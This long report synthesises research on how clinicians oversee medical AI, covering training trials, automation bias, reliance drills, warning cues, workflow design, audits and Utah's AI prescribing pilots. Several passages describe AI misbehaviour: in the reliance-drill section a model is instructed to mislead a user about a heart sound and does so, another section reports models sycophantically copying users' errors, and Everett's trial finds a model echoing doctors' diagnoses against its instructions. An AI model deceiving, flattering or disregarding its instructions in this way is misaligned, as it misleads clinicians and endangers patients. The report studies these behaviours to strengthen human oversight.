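Physicians with GPT-4o scored an average of 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. But GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so after 20 hours of training, these physicians still did not meet the standard of outperforming the AI alone. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. A busy physician who lists fewer findings loses points without necessarily having reasoned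 worse, while a language model writes full answers by default.

LUMS reports that the physicians outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases, and quotes Qazi as saying that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A reviewer who could tell these cases from the rest would be very valuable. The average score suggests that the physicians lost more in the other cases than they gained in that 31%.

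All the participants took the course before the researchers divided them into groups, so the 27.5 points measure how much GPT-4o helped trained physicians, not how much the course helped. Physicians without the course might have gained just as much from GPT-4o, though the paper concludes that its result underscores "the critical need for AI education".

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points, which some researchers attributed to a lack of skill in prompting. The Pakistani course may have taught that skill, but comparing the two trials can't show whether this explains the 27.5-point gain from access in Lahore, because the trials also differed in the model, the cases and the doctors. Most importantly, physicians without AI scored 74% in the GPT-4 trial and 43% in Lahore,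 so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve.

The second trial tested oversight more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) gave 44 AI-trained physicians 75 minutes to work through six cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 were given recommendations into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases.

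| | GPT-4o's own advice | Errors in half of the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o. The flawed advice couldn't have affected physicians who never opened it, so the drop among those who read it was probably even larger.

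By the same reasoning, physicians reached the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of them never saw the error, so this isn't the rate at which they caught errors. It does show that many trained physicians can overcome bad advice or avoid it. But a large number did not, even after 20 hours of training in how to evaluate a model's output and with more than 12 minutes allowed per case, which few would have had in ordinary practice.

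Like the first trial, this one had no untrained comparison group. Its advance registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), confirms that all participants were to complete the course beforehand. The course's effect is therefore unknown. If physicians without it would have lost 25 points to the planted errors, it prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost only ten, it made things worse, perhaps by making physicians more confident in using the model. The trial shows only that a course like this one does not make doctors immune to the model's errors. The same group has since tested warning cues on trained physicians, in Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

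### Medical students

A larger study of students had no comparison group either. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, piloted a short exercise with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started work on the wards. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then worked through a case in a web application, ranking the possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot.

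The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate, and left the scores of the other 94 unchanged. Students who had done badly at first gained the most, though some of that gain may be due to chance and to their greater room for improvement. When students rated how much the chatbot had influenced them, both those it had helped and those it had harmed reported more influence than those whose scores stayed the same. Students apparently did not know whether that influence had made them more accurate.

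All of these students had just heard about the limitations of AI, which suggests that a lecture is not enough to give students this ability. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding practice cases and a discussion led by teachers. That is sensible, because students would learn in the discussion whether the chatbot had been right, but the pilot can't show how much this would help.

### Comparisons with untrained people

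No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training and then counted the AI errors they caught. The closest evidence comes from people outside medicine, and most of it is about interventions much shorter than a course.

Vicente and Matute tested a very simple lesson, a written warning. Participants played a clinician and classified 60 invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each sample and was right 50 times, but it always misclassified one type of sample, in which the cells were split 60 to 40. In the first experiment, some students read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. In the other two, participants read a general warning that AI can make errors. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong.

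| | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, 175 students | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| Experiment 2, 198 participants | About 30% | About 17% | Not tested |
| Experiment 3, 243 participants | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, a further group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, the same information framed more favorably. They misclassified 20% of the samples. The difference from the group that read about the 20% of errors could be due to chance, but stating the error rate has no drawback for a teacher. All three groups did equally well on the other samples, so the warnings in this experiment did not lead people to reject good advice.

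The third experiment repeated the second and found that the warning gave almost no protection while the AI was on. People without AI got these samples wrong only 4% of the time, so the warned participants were making mistakes they could easily have avoided. Most of them also reported noticing errors in the AI's recommendations. Vicente and Matute stress a benefit that appeared after they switched the AI off, when warned participants repeated its error 15% of the time, compared with 24% for unwarned participants. But this difference was not statistically significant, and the evidence from the three experiments together is mixed. A clinician with a difficult ultrasound image would also find it much harder than these participants did to see that the AI was wrong.

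Longer lessons have changed how people use AI more than how well they judge it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils took a short workshop on AI before solving science problems with a language model. They accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions than pupils who had not taken the workshop. But they were hardly better at telling a vague prompt from a good one, so in signal detection terms the workshop seems to have made them more suspicious without making them much more discriminating.

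*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after a lesson on prompting. The lesson improved the assistant's advice because the assistant copied participants' wrong rankings less often, but errors from earlier in the conversation still carried over. The study suggests that it is worth teaching doctors to describe a patient's symptoms without adding a suspected diagnosis, though the model will still tend somewhat to agree with them.

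### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Psychologists studied the same problem in industrial control rooms long before hospitals bought AI. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that exposing people to rare failures of an automated aid during training reduced complacency, which they measured by how thoroughly people checked the aid's output. In a related experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only warned that it might fail.

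People who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely and overlooked fewer of the faults that the aid did not report. They did not learn to check its diagnoses any better, though, and followed wrong ones as often as the people who had only received the warning.

If clinicians learn in the same way, a course has to include every kind of error that matters. Radiologists who practise on mammograms where the AI has overlooked a cancer may search unmarked images more carefully but still accept a false mark. The endocrinologist using the thyroid software needs practice with both missed cancers and false flags on cysts. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in checking the diagnoses. But its result is consistent with people learning about particular failures rather than about fallibility in general.

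*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people's behaviour changed more after an aid had failed than after it had worked well. A few planted errors may therefore be enough to teach trainees caution, but they could also make trainees too distrustful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which users' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, although it was performing about as well as they should have expected.

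In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had also co-written the 2008 experiments in which training helped. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it, and that reduction may still be worth paying for in a hospital.

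### Reliance drills

People forget what they learned in a course, and they behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing them during ordinary work. In a reliance drill, the organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and watches whether the user follows it. The drills are modelled on simulated phishing attacks, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who clicks on them.

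Hunter and colleagues work through the case of doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. They divide the work into five steps:

1. The hospital decides what kind of error to plant. It should be hard to spot at a glance but serious enough that a doctor who missed it would have written a better email alone.
2. It assesses the risk. The email system could prevent doctors from sending anything during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a message is urgent.
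3. It runs the drill. In about one email in a thousand, an instruction to the model makes it include a small piece of false medical information.
4. It looks for side effects, and explains to doctors afterwards that they should neither ignore AI nor trust it blindly.
5. It corrects over-reliance, at first by telling doctors what they missed. If many of them miss errors, it could offer a course or change how they work.

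The errors are easy to produce. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to mislead its user about a patient with a particular abnormal heart sound. The model said the sound indicated a narrowed valve and gave a plausible explanation. The right answer was a hole between two chambers of the heart, which the model usually gave without that instruction.

Doctors would probably fail many of these drills at first, since most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed any given serious error in the drafts. A drill would show whether a hospital's own staff miss such errors when using its software under its usual time pressure, which no classroom exercise can do. Telling doctors immediately when they miss an error would also give them feedback they rarely get from real cases.

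The drill has weaknesses as a measurement. A doctor who checks 50 drafts a day would meet only about 12 planted errors a year, which is too few to judge an individual, though a hospital could pool the results for a department. In the basic version, a doctor who rejected every draft would also pass. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could make people rely on AI too little. To detect this, a hospital would need to count how many correct drafts doctors rejected.

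A further difficulty is that they define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. By that definition, a junior doctor who accepts a wrong drug dose because they don't know the right one is not over-reliant. A lesson in vigilance won't help this doctor, who needs to learn about the drug. The hospital can't use a drill to tell this doctor from a careless one unless it also knows how each would have done without AI.

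Drills could also damage morale, since employees may become anxious if they think their tools could be misleading them at any moment. Hunter and colleagues add that some might switch to chatbots that the hospital doesn't monitor. In some settings, planted errors are too dangerous for live work. Their example is nuclear command, where drills would need a separate training environment. A sepsis alert seems closer to that case than an email about a repeat prescription is, because a nurse who hesitates over a false score may delay urgent treatment.

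### What medicine could copy from aviation

Airline pilots train repeatedly for the failure of automated systems. Ong and colleagues, who are eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, report that the European Union requires 48 hours in a realistic simulator every three years. That averages 16 hours a year throughout a pilot's career, whereas the physicians in Qazi's trials received 20 hours of training once. Pilots also record altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan, to keep track of the flight while the autopilot is in control. If they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand it again.

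Ong and colleagues propose simulations in which clinical AI fails, followed by a structured discussion, to teach clinicians when to trust, question and override it. They also propose a minimum amount of work without AI, to guard against deskilling, and "surprise breaks" in which the AI becomes unavailable without warning. They cite the reliance drill in support of these breaks, but a break tests whether an endocrinologist can still examine a thyroid unaided, whereas a drill tests whether they can resist a confident wrong answer. Vicente and Matute's participants, who classified samples almost perfectly on their own, show that someone can have the first ability without the second.

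Some parts of medicine already rehearse emergencies. Eye surgeons have drills for a rare complication of cataract surgery in which the jelly inside the eye escapes, though Ong and colleagues say that hospitals tend to run them ad hoc and without regulation. To train clinicians on AI as airlines train pilots, medicine would need several things that it mostly lacks:

- **Realistic copies of the software.** A flight simulator reproduces a standard cockpit. Hospitals use many different AI products and patients vary much more than aircraft do, so vendors would have to supply versions of their own systems that a teacher could make fail.
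- **Known failure modes.** Aviation systems have defined limits and standard alerts. A language model can produce a false statement in the same confident tone as a true one.
- **Regular measurement of staff.** Few doctors face a test of their diagnostic accuracy after they qualify as specialists. The people who grade images in the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease are an exception.
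- **An authority with money and power.** Aviation has central, well-resourced bodies that enforce its rules, while the equivalent in healthcare is often fragmented.

In a flight simulator, the instructor also knows which engine has failed, and the pilot finds out within minutes whether the response was right. Medical training could not fully match this even with unlimited money. A teacher of thyroid ultrasound, for example, can use only nodules with a confirmed diagnosis, which tend to be those that looked suspicious enough for a biopsy or an operation.

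The evidence that simulator training made flying safer is indirect. Airline passenger deaths have halved every decade, as Ong and colleagues point out, but aircraft, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved. Trained pilots can still become complacent. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle they had set up wrongly, failed to notice the aircraft getting too slow, and crashed at San Francisco. The comparison with aviation is a good reason to try recurrent practice in hospitals, and to measure whether it works there before making it compulsory.

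### A trial that would settle the question

The missing experiment is simple. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to a course in AI literacy, training on the particular product, or practice on examples of its errors. They would then count the errors the clinicians catch and the correct outputs they wrongly change. The researchers should assign whole departments, because colleagues in the same department would tell each other what they had learned.

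The comparison group should spend the same number of hours on ordinary clinical teaching, such as reading thyroid ultrasounds without AI. Otherwise the trial could not show whether oversight training is the better use of the time. If endocrinologists who had practiced reading ultrasounds caught as many of the software's errors as those who had studied the software, a hospital would do better to teach ultrasound, because that also helps patients whose scans the software doesn't analyze.

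All the clinicians would first read some cases unaided, so that researchers could tell a lack of skill from misplaced trust. They would then use the real product with its real errors, since planted ones may be easier or harder to spot. The researchers should keep errors as infrequent as is practical. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, each clinician has to read 200 cases to see ten errors, and realistic rates for missed cancers would require thousands. The researchers should repeat the test after six months, and again after a software update, because clinicians will have forgotten some of the course and gained more experience with the product. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm many times.

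The trial would have to be large, mainly to detect a small rise in how often clinicians override correct outputs. Suppose clinicians without the course catch 40% of this software's errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct outputs. A course that raises the catch rate to 50% corrects five more errors in every 1,000 cases, but that gain is lost if the course also raises the false override rate by just over half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the better catch rate, researchers would need about 75 clinicians in each group, if clinicians differ moderately from one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.1). To detect the half-point rise in false overrides, they would need more than 100 in each group even if clinicians did not differ at all. Researchers who ran a smaller trial and reported only the errors caught could recommend a course that made care slightly worse.

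Hunter and colleagues have outlined a cheaper experiment, in which about 150 medical students would each answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions within an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI assistance, and a third would have the same assistance plus one or two drills with planted errors and immediate feedback. An optional fourth group would see the planted errors without feedback, which would show whether students learn from the errors themselves or from the explanation. Unlike Qazi's trials, this experiment would randomise who receives the training. But it would last only an hour, so it could not show whether the training still has an effect a week later, and it would test students on exam questions rather than doctors with patients.

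A hospital group could run the larger trial as part of its normal business. If it plans to train 40 departments over two years, it can randomize the order. Every department still gets the course, and those still waiting serve as the comparison for those already trained. With enough departments, the group could also count needless biopsies and late diagnoses, which matter more to patients than test scores.

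## Workflow design and monitoring as alternatives to training

Instead of training clinicians, a hospital can change the task. It can flag the outputs most likely to be wrong, change when the doctor sees the AI's answer, or make approval a separate step. It can also have software check the doctor's decisions, rather than having the doctor check the software's, and look for errors across thousands of patients. Several of these measures, unlike training so far, have been tested in randomised trials that compared clinicians who had the measure with clinicians who did not.

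### Warning cues

Unlike a general warning about AI, a cue shown beside individual outputs could help an endocrinologist decide which ones to doubt, as long as the cue appears more often with wrong outputs than with correct ones.

Qazi and colleagues tested such cues in a randomised trial released in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians, all with AI training, worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

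The true benefit could therefore be large or too small to matter much. The score also averages all six cases. If the cues helped only in the three cases where the advice was wrong, the gain there would be about 15 points, but the average can't show whether that happened or whether the cues made physicians doubt some correct advice.

According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. Only two of the raters were independent of the adviser, because ChatGPT-5.1 runs on GPT-5.1.

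Averaging protects against overconfidence that not all the models share. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 95% and the third at 40%, the average is about 77% and the light turns red. But if all three make the same mistake and rate it at 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for most correct recommendations. The value of extra raters therefore depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If each model misses 20% of errors independently, all three will miss the same error less than 1% of the time, but if they always miss the same errors, together they will still miss 20%.

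The trial probably understates this problem. The researchers inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice it might never have given. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the same model may well rate that mistake highly, and other models trained on similar text may do the same.

Errors were also far more common in the trial than they would be in a clinic. If the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, about nine in ten red lights in the trial would have marked an error. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, only three in ten would. Doctors who find that most red lights are false alarms may stop looking at them.

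### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

Many proposals for better oversight ask doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with showing doctors the AI's answer first. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to list its own diagnoses, compare them with the doctor's and criticise each one.

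| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who judged first, then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so the 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found greater benefits when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first. In the heart-sound trial, doctors who judged first caught no more errors.

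These results don't show that the AI-first order is safer. GPT-4 did well on Everett's cases, so anything that led physicians to follow it more closely would have raised their scores, whereas following a worse system more closely would lower them. Even with GPT-4, physicians who consulted the AI second improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases but made them worse in 12. Some of the improvement may come from thinking about the case twice, because the 75% baseline is these physicians' score on their own first answers.

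Everett and colleagues also found that the AI copied the doctors. They examined 58 cases in detail. When the model received the doctor's answers first, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it answered first, this happened only 3% of the time. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but it did not always do so. A doctor who pastes a mistaken diagnosis into a chatbot may therefore get it back as an apparently independent second opinion. Engineers can prevent this by having the software get the AI's answer before giving it the doctor's.

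Having doctors judge first may still be useful to the hospital. If the software stores each doctor's reading before showing its own, the hospital can count disagreements across its doctors and could notice a malfunction even if every doctor deferred to the AI.

A third option is to show suggestions throughout the consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a commercial product that listens to the conversation and continually updates a list of diagnoses. Pinilla works for the product's maker. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it, though the doctors without it could not look anything up. Consultations with the AI took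 about 11% longer.

The software also generated suggestions in consultations where doctors could not see them, so the researchers could estimate how often doctors would make the same errors without its influence. When its leading suggestions were wrong, 56% of doctors who saw them made the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 39% of those who did not. The 17-point difference may be automation bias, but it could also be due to chance because the study was small. A hospital that counted every shared error as blind acceptance would greatly exaggerate the bias, since many doctors would have made the same error anyway.

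### Approval as a separate step

In an ordinary clinic, the doctor interviews the patient, considers the AI's output and explains the plan within a few minutes. Google researchers separated these tasks with g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat without giving them a diagnosis or advice (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). A second program checks every message and removes any advice.

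After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note alongside the full transcript and can edit any part of the note. The physician then either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient. Because the patient receives no medical advice until then, the physician can do this work at a quieter time of day, without anyone waiting in the room.

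This arrangement also makes it easier to act on a rejection. If the thyroid software needs the endocrinologist's approval to book a biopsy, doing nothing prevents a needless one, whereas the endocrinologist would have to undo a decision if the software booked biopsies unless someone objected. However, a forgotten approval could delay a necessary biopsy.

In 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either a group of early-career physicians or a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same ban on advice. The decisions in g-AMIE's cases were also better after a supervising physician had reviewed them, and reviewing its work took less time than full consultations had in earlier research. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians,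 who do not normally interview patients under these restrictions.

Better decisions after review may reflect better drafts, so the comparison does not show how many errors the supervising physicians caught. The physicians also depended on the questions the AI had asked. If g-AMIE never asked a patient with a lump in the neck about hoarseness, the transcript would contain no answer for the physician to notice. In Biro's experiment, the faulty replies to patients also needed a doctor's approval, and most doctors missed the errors. A hospital can allot more time to a separate review step, but adding the step does not make that time available.

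### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual roles of clinician and AI. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, examine patients and make the decisions, while a language model checks their entries for mistakes in the background. A clinician who ignores the AI is no worse off than one without it, whereas a reviewer who stops checking an AI's decisions leaves its errors uncorrected.

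*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a tool that gives clinicians feedback. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing.

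The developers had to decide which problems justified interrupting the clinician. They made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. Alerts about gaps in the patient's history appeared so often that the developers relaxed the rule that triggered them. When alerts appeared only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, clinicians had often already explained the next steps and were uncomfortable changing them.

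Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In absolute terms, about one visit in 18 avoided a diagnostic error. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. But even 35% is a high rate for a tool designed to interrupt only when necessary.

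Patients in both groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. The researchers, from Penda and OpenAI, which made the underlying model, also judged care by clinicians' notes. Software that reminds clinicians to complete their notes can make care look better than it is.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial at the same network. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the AI, but not statistically significantly so (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly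 across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other.

The trial confirmed that the records improved, as experts were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in notes from the AI group. It is still uncertain whether patients benefited. Few patients in either group had a treatment failure, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. This range rules out a large benefit over two weeks but not a modest one.

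An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4%. Unlike the physicians in most automation-bias experiments, these clinicians seem to have relied on the AI too little, even though the alerts were impossible to miss.

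### Audits, subgroups and the power to suspend

None of these measures would reveal that a system had become less accurate over the past year or was failing one group of patients. An institution has to collect results to detect such problems. Penda's quality team audited the first version of its tool by scoring the output in 100 randomly chosen cases. One case had too little information to judge, and the team found nothing unsafe in the other 99. This result is still compatible with a true rate of unsafe advice as high as 3%. The expert panel in the later trial reviewed ten times as many cases and rated 11 red alerts as unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 as somewhat so. The rates are not directly comparable, because the tool had changed and the panel looked only at red alerts.

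An audit also has to include cases in which the software raised no concern, because any problems it missed will be among them. A hospital that reviewed only the nodules flagged by the thyroid software could learn how often the software flags harmless cysts, but it would never find the cancers the software had overlooked.

Subgroup checks need even more data. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect differed by age, sex or time of visit, but only 196 patients in the whole analysis had a treatment failure. One would expect about three failures among the 136 patients over 55. A hospital with so few failures among older patients can't conclude that the tool works equally well for them. It could pool its results with those of other hospitals or measure something more common than treatment failure, such as the share of alerts that experts consider wrong.

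Someone also needs the power to act on bad results. Utah has been letting companies test AI on tasks normally reserved for licensed clinicians, including Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it and recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had medical expertise but could only recommend a suspension, and the decision belonged to other officials. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

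The dispute doesn't show that the state was wrong, since the board objected to how Utah had approved the programme and to risks it foresaw, and a professional board may also have an interest in protecting doctors' work. But a hospital could avoid a similar dispute by deciding beforehand what evidence would justify a suspension, such as an audit finding that more than 2% of outputs are unsafe. Institutions also need such evidence to bear the responsibility that Abulibdeh and colleagues want to shift to them.

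### When to stop reviewing every case

If monitoring works well enough, a hospital may ask whether a clinician still needs to look at each output. The analysis of 52 studies found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely do better than either alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times column by an internal medicine specialist, gives figures for what appears to be the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

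Research on language models suggests a similar conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians using AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. They describe this evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

These averages support giving clinicians AI, but they are only weak evidence for requiring clinicians to review its output. They don't justify ending review everywhere, because in a substantial minority of studies the clinician and AI together did outperform either alone. Whether that is true in a particular clinic depends on its software and staff. A hospital can find out by recording the AI's original output, the reviewer's decision and the confirmed diagnosis for each patient.

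Utah's acne pilot is meant to reduce physician review in stages. Nolla Health's app assesses photographs of a patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports the pilot's approval on 5 October 2026. According to HealthDay, physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it within the week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

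Acne is a sensible place to start. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems. The most likely side effects are redness and dryness, which patients can see and report at a weekly check-in. If thyroid software misses a cancer, however, the patient may feel well for years, so nobody would report the error. It would be discovered only if a monthly sample included that patient.

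The first stage's 100 patients are a small sample, like the 100 cases in Penda's audit. With eight medicines to choose from, the stage includes an average of only 12 or 13 patients for each. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician in Doctronic's pilot must verify the first 250 renewals in every class of drug. A problem with one class is therefore less likely to be hidden by good results for the others.

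News reports describe Nolla's stages by the number of patients rather than by the AI's performance, although the company must report how often the AI and the physicians agree. In a third Utah pilot, run by Legion, the AI must meet agreement thresholds to advance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* says physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would meet the first threshold about one time in eight but would almost certainly miss the second. By the time it failed, though, patients in the second stage would already have received their prescriptions.

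Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate. Physicians could avoid this by choosing a treatment based on the photographs and medical history before seeing the AI's recommendation. This would take longer, but only for the few hundred cases used to decide whether to loosen review.

Reducing review leaves the question of who is responsible for a bad prescription. HealthDay reports that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, which is close to the nominal oversight that critics warn about. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) instead makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars its terms of use from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. An injured patient can therefore pursue the company whether or not a doctor saw the case. The state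 adds that the agreement is not an endorsement. John Whyte, the head of the AMA, still objects that AI should not practise medicine alone and doubts that it can meet the standards expected of humans.

Between reviewing everything and reviewing a random tenth, a hospital could have doctors review the outputs that a warning cue marks as doubtful, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose the thyroid software makes 50 errors in 1,000 readings, and the 200 most doubtful readings contain 35 of them. A doctor who concentrates on those 200 and catches 60% of their errors would correct 21. To correct as many across all 1,000 in the same total time, the doctor would have to catch 42% of errors with a fifth of the time for each reading. The random sample could find some of the other 15 errors, which are in readings the cue does not mark.

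### What still depends on training

Some of these changes require nothing new from clinicians. An engineer can hide the doctor's diagnosis from the AI, hold a biopsy booking until someone approves it, or record every disagreement, and the change takes effect for all staff on the first day.

Warning cues require more of the user. Qazi's trial enrolled only physicians with at least ten hours of instruction in using a language model, including practice in evaluating its output. The 7.6-point gain therefore came on top of training, and nobody knows whether untrained physicians would benefit more or less. At a minimum, physicians have to learn that an orange light does not mean the advice is right.

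The physicians in Everett's trial received a live demonstration and a reminder that the AI could be wrong. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for gains that ordinary GPT-4 had not produced in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases. But experience may explain part of the improvement, because 32% of participants in Goh's trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in Everett's. The physicians who supervised g-AMIE had at least five years of practice and had supervised other clinicians before. Their results are weak evidence of how a newly qualified doctor would perform with the same interface.

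At Penda, the tool's effect grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use it and explaining what it was for. In the later trial, the researchers added no incentives or enforcement, and clinicians left much good advice unused. A short course on how often red alerts are right might help, but some clinicians may have had reasons that training cannot remove, such as a patient who could not afford the recommended test.

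Monitoring depends least on what the clinician using the software knows about AI, but it needs auditors who can recognise bad care. It also needs clinicians who can still do the work themselves if an audit finds problems and the hospital has to switch the software off.
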